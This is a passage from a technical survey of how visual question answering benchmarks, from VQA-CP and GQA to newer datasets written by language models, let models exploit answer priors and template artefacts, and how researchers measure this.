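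*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model to base its answers on the parts of an image that people consider relevant. On VQA-CP v2, the methods raised UpDown's accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. When Shrestha and colleagues replaced the relevant regions with irrelevant or random ones, the scores stayed between 48.0% and 49.2%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is evidence that the gains did not come from using the relevant regions. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, which suggests that the methods worked by undoing some of what the model had learnt about common answers. Training the model to give every answer a score of zero on 1% of the questions was about as effective, at 48.9%.

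### Scoring rare and common answers separately

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) avoids some of these problems by leaving the training set unchanged. Its benchmark, GQA-OOD, uses GQA, a dataset of program-generated questions about real photographs. GQA sorts its questions into narrow groups by both the type of question and the things mentioned, so "red" can be a common answer to questions about roses and a rare one to questions about violets.

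Kervadec and colleagues kept only the groups with clearly uneven answers, as measured by entropy. Within each group, an answer belongs to the "tail" of rare answers if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer, and otherwise to the "head" of common ones. For example, if a group of 100 questions has the answers "picture" (60), "clock" (25), "mirror" (10) and "star" (5), the average is 25 and the limit is 30, so only "picture" is in the head. This definition of rare is broad, since it includes "clock", the answer to a quarter of the questions.

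| Model | All | Tail | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only network | 30.7% | 24.0% | 34.8% |
| UpDown | 46.4% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| LXMERT | 54.6% | 49.8% | 57.7% |

LXMERT, which was trained on about nine million image-text pairs before GQA, did best of the seven models but still scored 7.9 points lower on rare answers than on common ones. These gaps are much smaller than the falls on VQA-CP, partly because GQA's builders had already evened out its answers. The gaps grow as the definition of rare becomes stricter, and accuracy on the rarest answers is about 30 points below overall accuracy.

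Models with similar overall scores can differ more on questions with rare answers. Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDown once on GQA's balanced training set and once on the raw, unbalanced data. The balanced version scored 60.7% overall and the unbalanced version 59.8%, but on questions with rare answers (the tail) they scored 45.4% and 41.9%.

Debiasing methods did badly on GQA-OOD. Learned-mixin adds a helper that uses the training prior, which is meant to make the main model learn less of that prior, and removes the helper after training. It raised UpDown's accuracy from 40.1% to 52.0% on VQA-CP v2, but lowered it from 42.1% to 32.2% on the rare answers of GQA-OOD. The other two methods tested also lowered accuracy on rare answers. A method that made the model use the image more should have raised accuracy on these answers too.

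Poor vision seems to cause much of the difficulty models have with rare answers. Kervadec and colleagues gave one model a correct list of the objects in each scene instead of the photograph, and its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This fits the invented example above, in which the prior determines the answer only because the model's reading of the image is unreliable. However, the list came from the same annotations as the questions, so this model had information unusually well suited to answering them.

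When the correct answer was in the tail, LXMERT gave a head answer 25% of the time, and 42% of the time under a stricter definition of rare. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) found the same tendency on VQA v1 and v2, where models' wrong answers to "How many" questions were often the numbers most common in training. The paper turns this into a "language prior score", which multiplies the error rate for each predicted answer by σ(share of that answer in training), where σ is the sigmoid function, and averages the results. But σ only rises from 0.50 to 0.73 as the share goes from 0 to 1. An answer with a 27% share gets only 13% more weight than one with almost none, so the score mostly measures how often a model is wrong.

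### Shortcuts that combine the question and the image

The shortcuts described so far all work without the image. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for shortcuts that need it. If a question contains "what" and "sport", and there is a racket in the image, "tennis" is nearly always the correct answer. A model that has learnt this rule uses the image, so a question-only test will not expose the shortcut. But the rule fails when the question is "What sport field is in the background?" and the field behind the racket is for soccer.

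To find such rules, Dancette and colleagues ran an object detector on the VQA v2 images and listed the question words, detected objects and answer for each training example. A program then searched for combinations that often occur together. It kept a rule if its words and objects predicted the answer at least 30% of the time and at least about eight examples supported it. This produced about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which combine words with objects. The tennis rule is right for 98.05% of the 667 training examples it applies to, and for 98.97% of the 291 it applies to in the validation set.

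Their benchmark, VQA-CE, consists of the 63,298 validation questions on which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. On another 147,681 "easy" questions, at least one rule is right. The training set is unchanged, so anyone can score an existing model on both parts without retraining it.

| Model | All | Counterexamples | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 42.26% | 0.00% | 61.13% |
| Question-only network | 44.12% | 11.59% | 58.61% |
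| UpDown | 63.52% | 33.91% | 76.69% |
| BLOCK | 63.89% | 32.91% | 77.65% |
| ViLBERT | 67.77% | 39.24% | 80.50% |

The rules alone score nearly as well as the question-only network, although they ignore word order and the positions of objects. BLOCK combines the question and the image in a more elaborate way than UpDown. It scores slightly higher than UpDown overall but lower on the counterexamples, so its lead may come from learning shortcuts more thoroughly.

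The models that used images scored 28 to 31 points lower on the counterexamples than overall. This gap is only partly evidence of shortcuts, because "yes" and "no" are less frequent among the counterexamples, and questions on which a million simple rules fail are probably harder in other ways too.

More direct evidence comes from cases where a model gives the same wrong answer that a rule predicts. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It applies to 31 validation questions and is wrong on four. UpDown and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" to all 31, including those four, while the question-only network never did. Dancette and colleagues chose this and similar rules because they closely matched the models' answers, so the examples show that such behaviour exists but not how common it is.

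Debiasing methods helped no more on VQA-CE than on GQA-OOD. Seven of them changed UpDown's accuracy on the counterexamples by between −1.66 and +0.50 points. The method with the highest VQA-CP v2 score, 58.95%, gained 0.45 points on the counterexamples and lost almost 10 points overall.

Even correct answers on a shifted test may not depend on the right part of the image. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) checked whether models based their answers on the regions that annotations mark as relevant. On GQA-OOD questions with rare answers, UpDown was right 43.72% of the time, but only 15.82% of its answers were both correct and based on those regions. For LXMERT, the figures were 47.09% and 16.06%. About two-thirds of each model's correct answers were therefore not based on the marked regions, though imperfect annotations could account for some of these.

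### Newer models

VQA-CP depends on controlling a model's training data, which is rarely possible with today's vision-language models. They learn from huge collections of images and text, which can include VQA-CP's test questions. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty with tests of PaliGemma-3B, a small model from Google, before and after further training on VQA v2.

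| PaliGemma-3B | VQA v2 validation | VQA-CP test | VQA-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on VQA v2 | 54.42% | 54.29% | 30.68% |
| After training on VQA v2 | 86.29% | 86.21% | 71.73% |

The model seems to handle VQA-CP well, but Huang and colleagues did not use VQA-CP's training set. The test answers are unusual only compared with that set, so the model was not tested on a shift in which answers are common. Some of the test questions also come from the VQA v2 training set, so the model had probably already been trained on them and their answers.

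The VQA-CE figures are more useful, since those questions come from the validation set. After training, the model scored 14.6 points lower on them than on the whole set, about half of UpDown's gap. Before training, the gap was 23.7 points, although the model could not yet have learned the rules from VQA v2's training questions. This suggests that much of the gap arises because the counterexamples are harder questions, though the model may have learned similar rules elsewhere.

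Researchers still make VQA-CP-style splits for medical images, where datasets are small enough for retraining. *MedCFVQA* (2025) rearranges two such datasets, SLAKE and RadVQA. In the new SLAKE split, the most common answer to "Which" questions is "liver" in training and "lung" in the test. In the new RadVQA split, the answer to questions starting with "Have" is mostly "yes" in training and always "no" in the test, so a program that inverted the training prior would get all of them right. *Cause-Effect Driven Optimization for Robust Medical Visual Question Answering with Language Biases* (2025) uses a fixed rule instead. For each question type, it splits the questions with the most frequent answer 39 to 1 between training and test, and those with the second most frequent answer 1 to 39. Anyone who knows the rule can exploit it, the weakness that Teney and colleagues described five years earlier.

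Researchers who cannot retrain a model because only its developer can do so can instead test it on images that contradict common expectations. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) does this with medical images of rare anatomy. In one experiment, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick received a prompt stating that the image probably showed atypical anatomy and giving the corresponding answer. The prompt asked for a different answer only if the image gave direct evidence for one. This reversed the accuracy gap between typical and atypical images, so the models' answers evidently depended heavily on the expectation set by the prompt. However, the prompt supplied the correct answer for the atypical images, so the experiment may show more about how easily a prompt can sway these models than about how strong their learnt priors are.

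*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) compares ordinary images with counterintuitive ones. LLaVA-NeXT-8B, DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored 35–37% on the counterintuitive set, while the average on the ordinary set was about 80%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.02% on the counterintuitive set and 91.95% on the ordinary one. All four are small models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The two sets also contain different kinds of questions, because asking what is odd in a picture makes no sense for an ordinary one. Some of the gap may therefore come from the questions rather than the models' expectations about the images.

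## Questions produced by rules from captions, scene graphs and metadata

The people who wrote VQA v1's questions could see the pictures, and their choice of what to ask gave away many of the answers. A program that builds questions by fixed rules avoids this problem, and it can build millions of them from captions or labels that people made for other purposes. This is a form of semi-automatic labelling, in which a program, translation system or language model produces the questions or answers, and people or other models check some of them. But fixed rules create their own patterns, and the questions inherit any omissions or errors in the captions or labels.

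### COCO-QA: from a caption to a question

COCO has about five human-written captions for each photograph. Ren, Kiros and Zemel (2015), in *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering*, converted these captions into COCO-QA, a set of 117,684 questions with one-word answers. Their program handles the caption "A man is riding a horse" as follows:

1. A parser identifies the subject ("a man"), the verb and the object ("a horse"). If the caption consists of two sentences joined by a conjunction, the program splits them.
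2. The program changes "a" to "the", which gives "the man is riding the horse".
3. It looks for a noun that could be an answer, using a dictionary database called WordNet, and replaces it with "what": "the man is riding what".
4. It moves "what" and "is" to the front. The question is "What is the man riding?" and the answer is "horse".

For number questions, the rules extract a number from the caption instead of a noun. For location questions, they extract a noun from a phrase that starts with "in", with extra rules to exclude clothing, since a phrase like "in a suit" doesn't describe a location. Colour questions all have the form "What is the color of the [object]?"

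The rules often fail on less tidy captions. One question reads "What does the man rid while wearing a black wet suit?", with the answer "surfboard". The caption presumably said that a man "rides a surfboard", and the program removed "es" instead of "s". "How many red velvet cup cakes with no frosting on a flowered plate?" has no verb, probably because its caption had none. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, attribute many of the errors to the way the program breaks up long sentences. One of their examples begins "What does an intersection show on one side and two double-decker buses" and has the answer "building". A model trained on thousands of such questions may learn to handle them, but one without that training could score lower because it misinterprets the wording. ViVQA, a Vietnamese benchmark covered later, inherits questions from COCO-QA.

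COCO-QA also covers only what people mention in captions. About 70% of its questions ask for an object, 17% for a colour, 7% for a number and 6% for a location. It has no yes/no questions, and Kafle and Kanan count only 435 different answers.

In the table below, the question-only model adds up learnt representations of the question's words and ignores their order. The image-only model receives the photograph and the type of question, but not the question itself. The best model averages three networks that receive both the photograph and the question.

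| Question type | Most common answer | Question only | Image and type only | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.30% | 37.52% | 43.02% | 57.84% |
| Object | 2.39% | 37.27% | 40.73% | 61.08% |
| Number | 36.06% | 43.56% | 29.26% | 47.66% |
| Colour | 14.57% | 34.75% | 42.68% | 51.48% |
| Location | 9.08% | 40.84% | 44.19% | 50.28% |

Ren and colleagues tried to prevent guessing by discarding questions with very rare answers and some of those with very common answers. This reduced the share of the most common answers from 24.98% to 7.30%, but, as shown earlier, evening out the overall frequencies does not stop a model from guessing from the wording. The question-only model's score was still 65% of the best model's.

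Repeated questions may have helped it, since 23.29% of the test questions also occur in the training set, and 18.70% occur there with the same answer. The answers to these repeated questions are not all easy to guess, though, because a question such as "What is the color of the cat?" can occur in training with several answers.

The image-only scores suggest another shortcut. Captions usually mention the most prominent things in a picture, so a model can often answer an object question correctly by naming one of them, without using the question. Ren and colleagues considered it an advantage that objects mentioned in captions are easier to detect, and noticed that their models sometimes wrongly answered with the most salient object.

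### GQA: from a scene graph to a question

Hudson and Manning (2019) built *GQA*, the dataset that Kervadec and colleagues later divided into common and rare answers. Its questions come from scene graphs, which list the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. A scene graph might record that a red apple is on a white table. Hudson and Manning took graphs for about 113,000 photographs, mostly from a collection called Visual Genome, merged synonyms, fixed typos and removed odd relations such as a hand "hugging" a bear.

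A program then filled in 524 question patterns, of which 250 were written by hand and 274 derived from VQA v1 questions. For the apple, it could produce "What color is the apple on the white table?" Each question comes with a list of the steps needed to answer it, in this case finding the white table, then the apple on it, then the apple's colour. To make questions with the answer "no", the program uses a plausible decoy. If a girl is eating cake, the question might be whether she is eating ice cream. The program also avoids questions that contain their own answer, such as "What color is the red apple?"

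This produced about 22 million questions, but some answers were far more common than others. To balance them, Hudson and Manning grouped the questions at two levels. "What color is the apple?" belongs to a global group of all colour questions and a local group about the colour of apples. Within each group, a program ranked the answers by frequency and worked down the list. At each step, it treated the answers reached so far as the head and all the rarer ones as the tail, and randomly discarded questions with head answers until the ratio of head to tail was below a set limit. It also kept the ratio between neighbouring answers within bounds, so that their order never changed.

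In an invented group of 100 questions about apples, the answer is "red" for 70, "green" for 20 and "yellow" for 10. If the limit is one to one, the first step discards 40 of the "red" questions, leaving 30 in the head and 30 in the tail. Always guessing "red" is then correct 50% of the time instead of 70%. The next step treats "red" and "green" together as the head. "Red" always remains the most common answer, because Hudson and Manning wanted to keep real-world tendencies in a weaker form.

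Unlike COCO-QA's filter, this procedure evens out the distribution of answers to similar questions, which raised answer entropy by 72%. Further steps removed near-duplicates and adjusted the mix of question types, leaving 1.7 million questions.

### How much bias the balancing left

The first column of results below comes from giving the most common answer in each local group. MAC, the best model in the paper, answers questions in several reasoning steps.

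| GQA questions | Most common answer | Question-only network | MAC | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.31% | 41.07% | 54.06% | 89.3% |
| Open | 16.99% | 22.69% | 38.91% | 87.4% |
| Binary | 47.53% | 61.90% | 71.23% | 91.2% |
| Whether an object is present | 54.00% | 74.33% | 81.49% | 88.1% |

On GQA, the question-only network's score was 76% of MAC's. On VQA v2, the language-only model's score was 73% of MCB's. GQA's balancing therefore did not obviously make the image more important to the overall score, although the models and the mix of questions differ.

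Hudson and Manning describe the network's results on binary questions as not far above chance, which is hard to reconcile with its 74.33% on questions about whether an object is present. Always giving the most common answer in each group gets only 54.00% of these right, so the balancing did roughly equalise "yes" and "no" within groups, and the network must have found other clues in the wording. The decoys may be one source, since a program chose them while people chose the real objects, and the two may differ systematically. Hudson and Manning also found that MAC did better on longer questions, and suggest that these may contain more clues.

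Kervadec and colleagues also measured the bias that remained after Hudson and Manning's balancing. They divided the entropy of the answers in each local group by the highest value possible for its number of distinct answers, and counted a group as imbalanced if the result was below 0.9. For a group with two answers, this means a split more uneven than about 68 to 32. Of the 132,062 validation questions, 51,045 (39%) were still in imbalanced groups.

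### Errors copied from the labels

A scene graph leaves out many things in a photograph, but a program that relies on it treats anything missing from the graph as missing from the picture. Hudson and Manning ran object detectors to catch such cases, with limited success. Luo, Sampat and colleagues checked 600 of the balanced questions by hand in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (2021). The reference answer was wrong for 6.7% of them. In one case, a white door and a green logo were labelled as the same colour. For 4.3%, the object in question wasn't clearly visible, and 5.8% could refer to more than one object.

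GQA also has only one reference answer per question, whereas VQA has ten. Luo and colleagues found that a synonym or a broader term would also have been correct for 9.1% of the questions. For example, GQA's scoring accepts "batter" but not "batsman" as the answer to "Who is holding the bat?" When they gave credit for automatically generated alternatives, LXMERT's score rose from 60.06% to 64.55% on GQA, but only from 69.98% to 70.80% on VQA v2. Some of the alternatives are too loose, such as "people" for "women", so the 4.5-point rise on GQA may overstate how much having a single reference answer lowers scores.

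*Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021) used rules to change one element of each GQA question, such as an object or an attribute. People scored about 4 percentage points lower on the changed questions, and mismatches between the images and their scene graphs accounted for 3.5 of those points. *AGQA* (2021), a benchmark that applies similar rules to videos, lists the same kinds of error. Where an annotation was missing, the rules sometimes produced an answer that wrongly implied an event had not happened, or marked only one answer as correct when a question had several.

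Most of these errors lower the scores of models that answer correctly, and they matter more as models improve. POPE, a popular test of whether models report objects that aren't there, takes its answers from COCO's object labels. According to *DASH* (2025), PaliGemma answered "yes" to only 137 of POPE's 4,500 questions about supposedly absent objects, and in 31 of those cases it was unclear whether the object was there. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels and found notable changes in the ranking of models.

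### OCR-VQA: from book metadata to a question

*OCR-VQA*, by Mishra, Shekhar and colleagues, uses 207,572 images of book covers to test whether models can read text. The questions come from templates about a book's title, author, genre, year or edition, and the answers come from its metadata. For example, "Who is the author of this book?" has the answer "Wallace Nutting" for a cover of *Vermont Beautiful*. Human annotators paraphrased the templates, for instance as "Who wrote this book?", and the original or the paraphrase was chosen at random to add some variety. The dataset has just over a million questions.

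The questions are repetitive, but many of the answers are nearly impossible to guess. The dataset has 203,471 different titles and 117,378 different authors, so knowing that a question asks for the author hardly helps a model that can't see the cover. How easily answers can be guessed therefore depends less on the number of question forms than on how evenly the answers to each form are distributed.

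Questions about genre are easier to guess, because there are only 32 genres and some of these questions need only a "yes" or "no". The best model in Mishra and colleagues' paper scored 58.2% on yes/no questions, 42.9% on authors and 22.0% on open genre questions. They report neither a question-only baseline nor the share of "yes" answers, so the 58.2% could be little better than guessing.

The metadata can also cause correct answers to lose marks. The cover collection was made to sort each book into one of the 32 genres, but a travel memoir could reasonably belong to two. If the metadata lists the memoir under biography, a model that answers "yes" to "Is this book related to travel?" may be marked wrong.

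### What rules make possible

Rules make it easy to produce many questions. COCO-QA was about nine times the size of DAQUAR, and Ren and colleagues point out that the same method works on any collection of captioned images.

The larger benefit of GQA is that researchers know what each question asks and which steps lead to the answer. They can therefore group questions by meaning instead of by their first few words, which made possible both the balancing and Kervadec and colleagues' split into common and rare answers. Kervadec and colleagues defend the artificial questions on these grounds, and add that the questions require no outside knowledge, so they test reasoning without also testing knowledge of facts.

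Knowing the steps behind each question also makes it possible to check whether a model's answers are consistent. A model that answers "red" to "What color is the apple?" should answer "yes" to "Is the apple red?" Questions written freely by crowd workers do not come with these logical links. Hudson and Manning took the questions that a model got right and tested it on others whose answers follow from them. MAC answered 81.59% of these correctly, the question-only network 68.68% and people 98.4%.

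Generating questions by rules makes the test narrower. GQA's answers cover 70.6% of those in VQA, and it has no "why" questions. MAC scored 52.1% on VQA after training only on GQA, which Hudson and Manning take as evidence that GQA's questions are realistic. But it scored 68.3% when trained on VQA. MAC trained on VQA scored 39.8% on GQA, slightly below the network that had trained on GQA's questions without any images.

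### Template artefacts in newer benchmarks

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, looked for similar patterns in newer benchmarks. They divided each test set into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part. This training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, which both use templates, and lowered it by 0.7 points on MMMU, which does not.

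Some of the patterns are simple. Over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". CV-Bench has 64 questions about whether books or another object is closer, and the books are closer in 60 of them.

Templates and automatic editing cause a different problem in benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise an unanswerable question. Builders often make these questions by altering ordinary ones. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) made them for the multiple-choice benchmark MM-UPD by removing the correct option, swapping in the options from another question, or swapping in another image.

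He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested whether such edits can be detected without comparing the image and the text. They gave the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the question and options, and recorded its internal activity just before it would have answered. They then trained a small classifier, or probe, on labelled examples to tell answerable from unanswerable items, and tested it on items it had not seen. They repeated the experiment with only the images.

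They report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly drawn unanswerable item a higher score than a randomly drawn answerable one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three unanswerable items score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two answerable ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the unanswerable item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. AUROC is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

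| How the unanswerable items were made | AUROC, text only | AUROC, image only |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, correct option removed | 100.00% | 49.81% |
| MM-UPD, options from another question | 99.77% | 50.00% |
| MM-UPD, image from another question | 50.01% | 83.99% |
| TUBench, table cells blanked out | 50.00% | 100.00% |

The two near-perfect text results mean different things. If a question about colour comes with a list of animals, anyone can see the mismatch without the picture, and Miyai and colleagues intended the options to be completely incompatible. Solving these items from the text is legitimate, but it does not test vision. When the correct option is missing, however, a model should normally need the picture to notice, so an AUROC of 100% means that the editing left a trace in the text. He and Chen attribute this to the removed options and standardised wording, and a shorter list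 of options would be one such trace.

These results show that the clues exist, but not that models use them. The probe learnt from labelled examples, which an ordinary model taking the test does not get. Each pair in the removed-option set consists of an original question and its damaged version. In 2024, with no hint that they could decline to answer, LLaVA-1.5 got only 0.6% of these pairs right and GPT-4V got 49.0%. The risk of inflated scores is greater for models trained on examples made in the same way. MM-UPD is still used, for example in *Dr. No* (2026), which tests a method for getting models to decline unanswerable questions.

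He and Chen's own benchmark, VAD-R, uses unedited photographs and questions written by a language model. They trained a text-only probe on the candidate questions and kept roughly the third that were hardest for it to classify. On the final 300 test questions, a new text-only probe had an AUROC of 48.05%, about the same as guessing. But both probes used the same underlying model, so the filtering had already removed the clues that this kind of probe detects most easily, and a probe using a different model might still detect others.

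## Questions and answers written by language models

Rules like COCO-QA's repeat the same sentence patterns. A language model can write more varied questions from the same captions, along with the answers and wrong options, and then judge the quality of the result. This avoids the template artefacts, but the same model's tendencies and mistakes can affect the questions, the answers and the checks.

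### How AutoViVQA produces a question

*AUTOVIVQA* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents a Vietnamese benchmark built almost entirely with language models. It has 37,077 questions about 19,411 COCO photographs, with five answers to each question.

The Vietnamese descriptions of the photographs come from Vista, a collection of over 700,000 samples. According to Tran, Bui and colleagues (2024), in *Vista*, Google's Gemini Pro wrote them. For the COCO part, it worked from the original captions and from boxes marking where objects are, without the photographs themselves. AutoViVQA then turns these descriptions into questions as follows:

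1. A program merges all the descriptions of a photograph into one text.
2. It chooses one of five reasoning levels, from recognising an object to reading text in the picture, and favours levels that are still short of their target share. The largest target, 40%, is for questions that combine several objects or actions.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes one question at that level and five short answers. The prompt demands natural Vietnamese and forbids details that the descriptions don't support.
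4. A program discards duplicates and malformed items, which removed 167 of 60,000.
5. A panel of models scores each item on 18 criteria covering the image, the scene, the language and the need for visual information. The threshold for each criterion is the median score in the dataset, and the panel decides by majority vote. An item needs at least nine passes.
6. A program evens out the question categories.

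About 37,000 items remained, and three bilingual annotators checked a random sample of 1,000. Elsewhere in the paper, Nguyen and colleagues describe translating English candidate questions, so some of the wording may also contain translation artefacts.

Tying the questions to descriptions limits what the model can invent, but it also restricts them to what captions mention, as in COCO-QA. Some answers can still be guessed without the image. One of the paper's two examples is "Why are they carrying umbrellas while riding the elephant?", and all five answers involve the sun or the heat. Someone who hasn't seen the picture would probably guess either sun or rain. The other example asks where a fire hydrant is, and the answers include "On a sidewalk" and "On the street", where most hydrants are. These examples show that some guessable questions pass the filter, though two are too few to show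 how common such questions are.

### Five answers from one model

In VQA v1, ten people looked at the picture separately, so the other nine could outvote one person's mistake. In AutoViVQA, one model writes all five answers from a single description of the picture. Nguyen and colleagues intend these answers to simulate several annotators and to help identify ambiguous questions. But if the description calls a wolf a dog, all five answers will probably be "dog", and their agreement is not evidence that the picture shows a dog.

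A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a set of correlated votes is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two voters. Five answers count as five independent answers if ρ = 0, as 5 / 4.2 = 1.2 if ρ = 0.8, and as one if ρ = 1. Nguyen and colleagues do not report ρ, but it is likely to be high when one model writes all five answers together.

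Using several models helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.391 on a text task, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, and even models from different families shared errors.

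Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, found much the same in visual question answering. On VQA v2, 17 vision-language models from eight families were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters by a related measure. The correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Some of this correlation arises because certain questions are easy for every model, so it overstates how many mistakes they share. Still, on 2.5% of the questions the best model was right and the weighted vote of all 17 was wrong. AutoViVQA's panel may have the same weakness. Nguyen and colleagues call its members independent, but they neither name them nor say how many there are.

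Five wordings give a correct answer more chances of matching a reference. However, VQA v1's scoring rule would work badly here. In both printed examples, all five answers are different strings, so a model that matched one would score only 0.33 under the plain formula. Extra wordings can also inflate scores. One reference places the hydrant "On a busy street", and a model that gives this answer matches even if the street is quiet.

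### What the panel's filter selects

Because each threshold is a median, about half of the items fail each criterion, whether the questions in the pool are excellent or poor. If the 18 verdicts on an item were coin flips, the item would have a 59% chance of nine or more passes. AutoViVQA kept 62% of its items. The close match may be a coincidence, since the real verdicts are surely correlated and the final balancing also removed some items. But a pool of almost any quality could give a similar survival rate, so the rate is not evidence of quality.

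A relative filter can still improve a dataset if its scores track quality. Testing this would require people to compare the items it kept with those it rejected, but the annotators checked only the kept items. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that training on the filtered data tripled one model's F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the references. But they compared it with the same model before this training, so unfiltered data might have helped as much.

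One of the criteria is a "visual grounding score", which estimates whether a question needs the image. An item can fail it and still be kept by passing nine of the other 17, although the balancing step favours items that score well on it. More importantly, the score is a model's judgement, which is a poor substitute for measuring this directly with a blind test, because some clues are hard to notice. *MIRAGE* (2026) lists biases from language-model question writers among the hidden cues that let models answer without images. The AutoViVQA paper reports no blind test, so the share of its questions that a model could guess is unknown.

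In *SOMA*, Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) did run a blind test on questions by the same writer, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used text annotations to write nearly all of their benchmark's multiple-choice questions about body movements in first-person videos. Four models answered the candidate questions without the video, and any question that at least two of them got right was removed. This eliminated 45.9% of the candidates. Some were removed because of lucky guesses, since four models guessing independently among four options would cause 26% of questions to be removed. If questions that require the video were removed at that rate, about 27% of the candidates would be answerable without it. The share could be quite different for AutoViVQA, which has no answer options.

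Human annotators checked whether the language in AutoViVQA was fluent, whether the answer fitted the image and whether the reasoning level was right, but not whether the answer could be guessed. Nguyen and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of the items had errors, such as vague questions or invented details. Agreement between annotators was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. These results support the claim that most answers are correct. But the umbrella question would meet all three criteria, even though its answer can be guessed.

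### What the question writer receives

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* tests how much a question-writing model's source material matters. It takes 540 images, each with an original question, from 21 existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four more questions for each image, each time with the same prompt asking for extremely challenging questions that require the image. Besides the image, it received the original question for the first variant and simpler sub-questions, all generated in one pass, for the second. For the third, it received the original question, sub-questions generated one at a time in a chat, and a summary of that chat. For the fourth, it received only the image.

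Eleven models answered all the questions with the images. Only six, all with openly available weights, also answered without the images, because running the commercial models again would have cost too much. The table shows the average score of the models in each group. The last column gives the share of Gemini's reference answers that human reviewers corrected.

| What Gemini received with the image | Eleven models, with image | Six open models, with image | Six open models, no image | Answers corrected |
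|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original question) | 56.9% | 50.3% | 6.4% | |
| Original question | 33.0% | 24.0% | 3.5% | 21.9% |
| Sub-questions from one pass | 40.6% | 33.2% | 5.7% | 11.7% |
| Original question, chat sub-questions and summary | 44.8% | 38.7% | 7.7% | 11.9% |
| Nothing else | 25.0% | 18.2% | 3.0% | 42.8% |

Every model did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% on the original questions to 10.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74.3% to 35.9%. Textual shortcuts can explain only a small part of this drop, although the paper presents it as a first sign that the new questions resist them. In the paper's blind test, the six open models answered only 6.4% of the original questions correctly without the image. Removing all of those correct guesses would lower their scores by about six points, but they fell by 32. The rest of the drop probably comes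 from harder questions, which the prompt requested.

Without the image, the six models earned 13% as many points as with it on the original questions, and 16% as many on the questions written from the image alone. By this measure too, withholding the source text from Gemini did not make the benchmark more dependent on vision.

The low blind scores are good evidence that these models could not simply guess the answers. The models had to compose their own answers, which makes guessing much harder than in a multiple-choice benchmark such as HumanVQA. They had also not been trained on the questions, and a question-only model that had been might find patterns they missed.

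When Gemini had only the image and no source text, reviewers corrected its answers two to four times as often as for the other variants. Without these corrections, a model that read the image correctly would have lost marks on many of these questions. AutoViVQA's much lower error rate suggests that descriptions help to keep answers correct, although its questions were probably easier too.

High error rates could also mean that some questions have no clear answer. To test this, the experimenters gave the models a worked example alongside each question, except for questions written from the image alone. Examples whose type matched the way the question had been written raised accuracy by 8.0 to 18.5 points on average. This suggests that many questions are answerable, but the examples also gave the models information about the picture, because they concerned the same image and included their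 answers.

### Wrong options that give away the right one

A blind test on untrained models can miss most of the clues in a text, as *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers, at the self-driving car company Zoox, asked what a particular vehicle or other road user was doing in a ten-second clip seen from above. Each clip already had a label, such as "lane change" or "U-turn". Gemini 2.5 turned the label into a question and a correct answer, then wrote three wrong options.

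The correct options were spread evenly across answer positions, and the researchers checked a sample of the questions for obvious clues such as length or jargon. Without the video, three untrained models scored between 29.6% and 38.1%, modestly above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers also trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on the questions with their videos, and it scored 93.8% on the test questions. With the video blanked out, it still scored 91.9% on questions that did not offer "agent not visible" as an option. These questions are a cleaner test because "agent not visible" is a sensible answer to a blank video. Expert labellers who could watch the videos averaged 88.7% on a sample of 360 questions.

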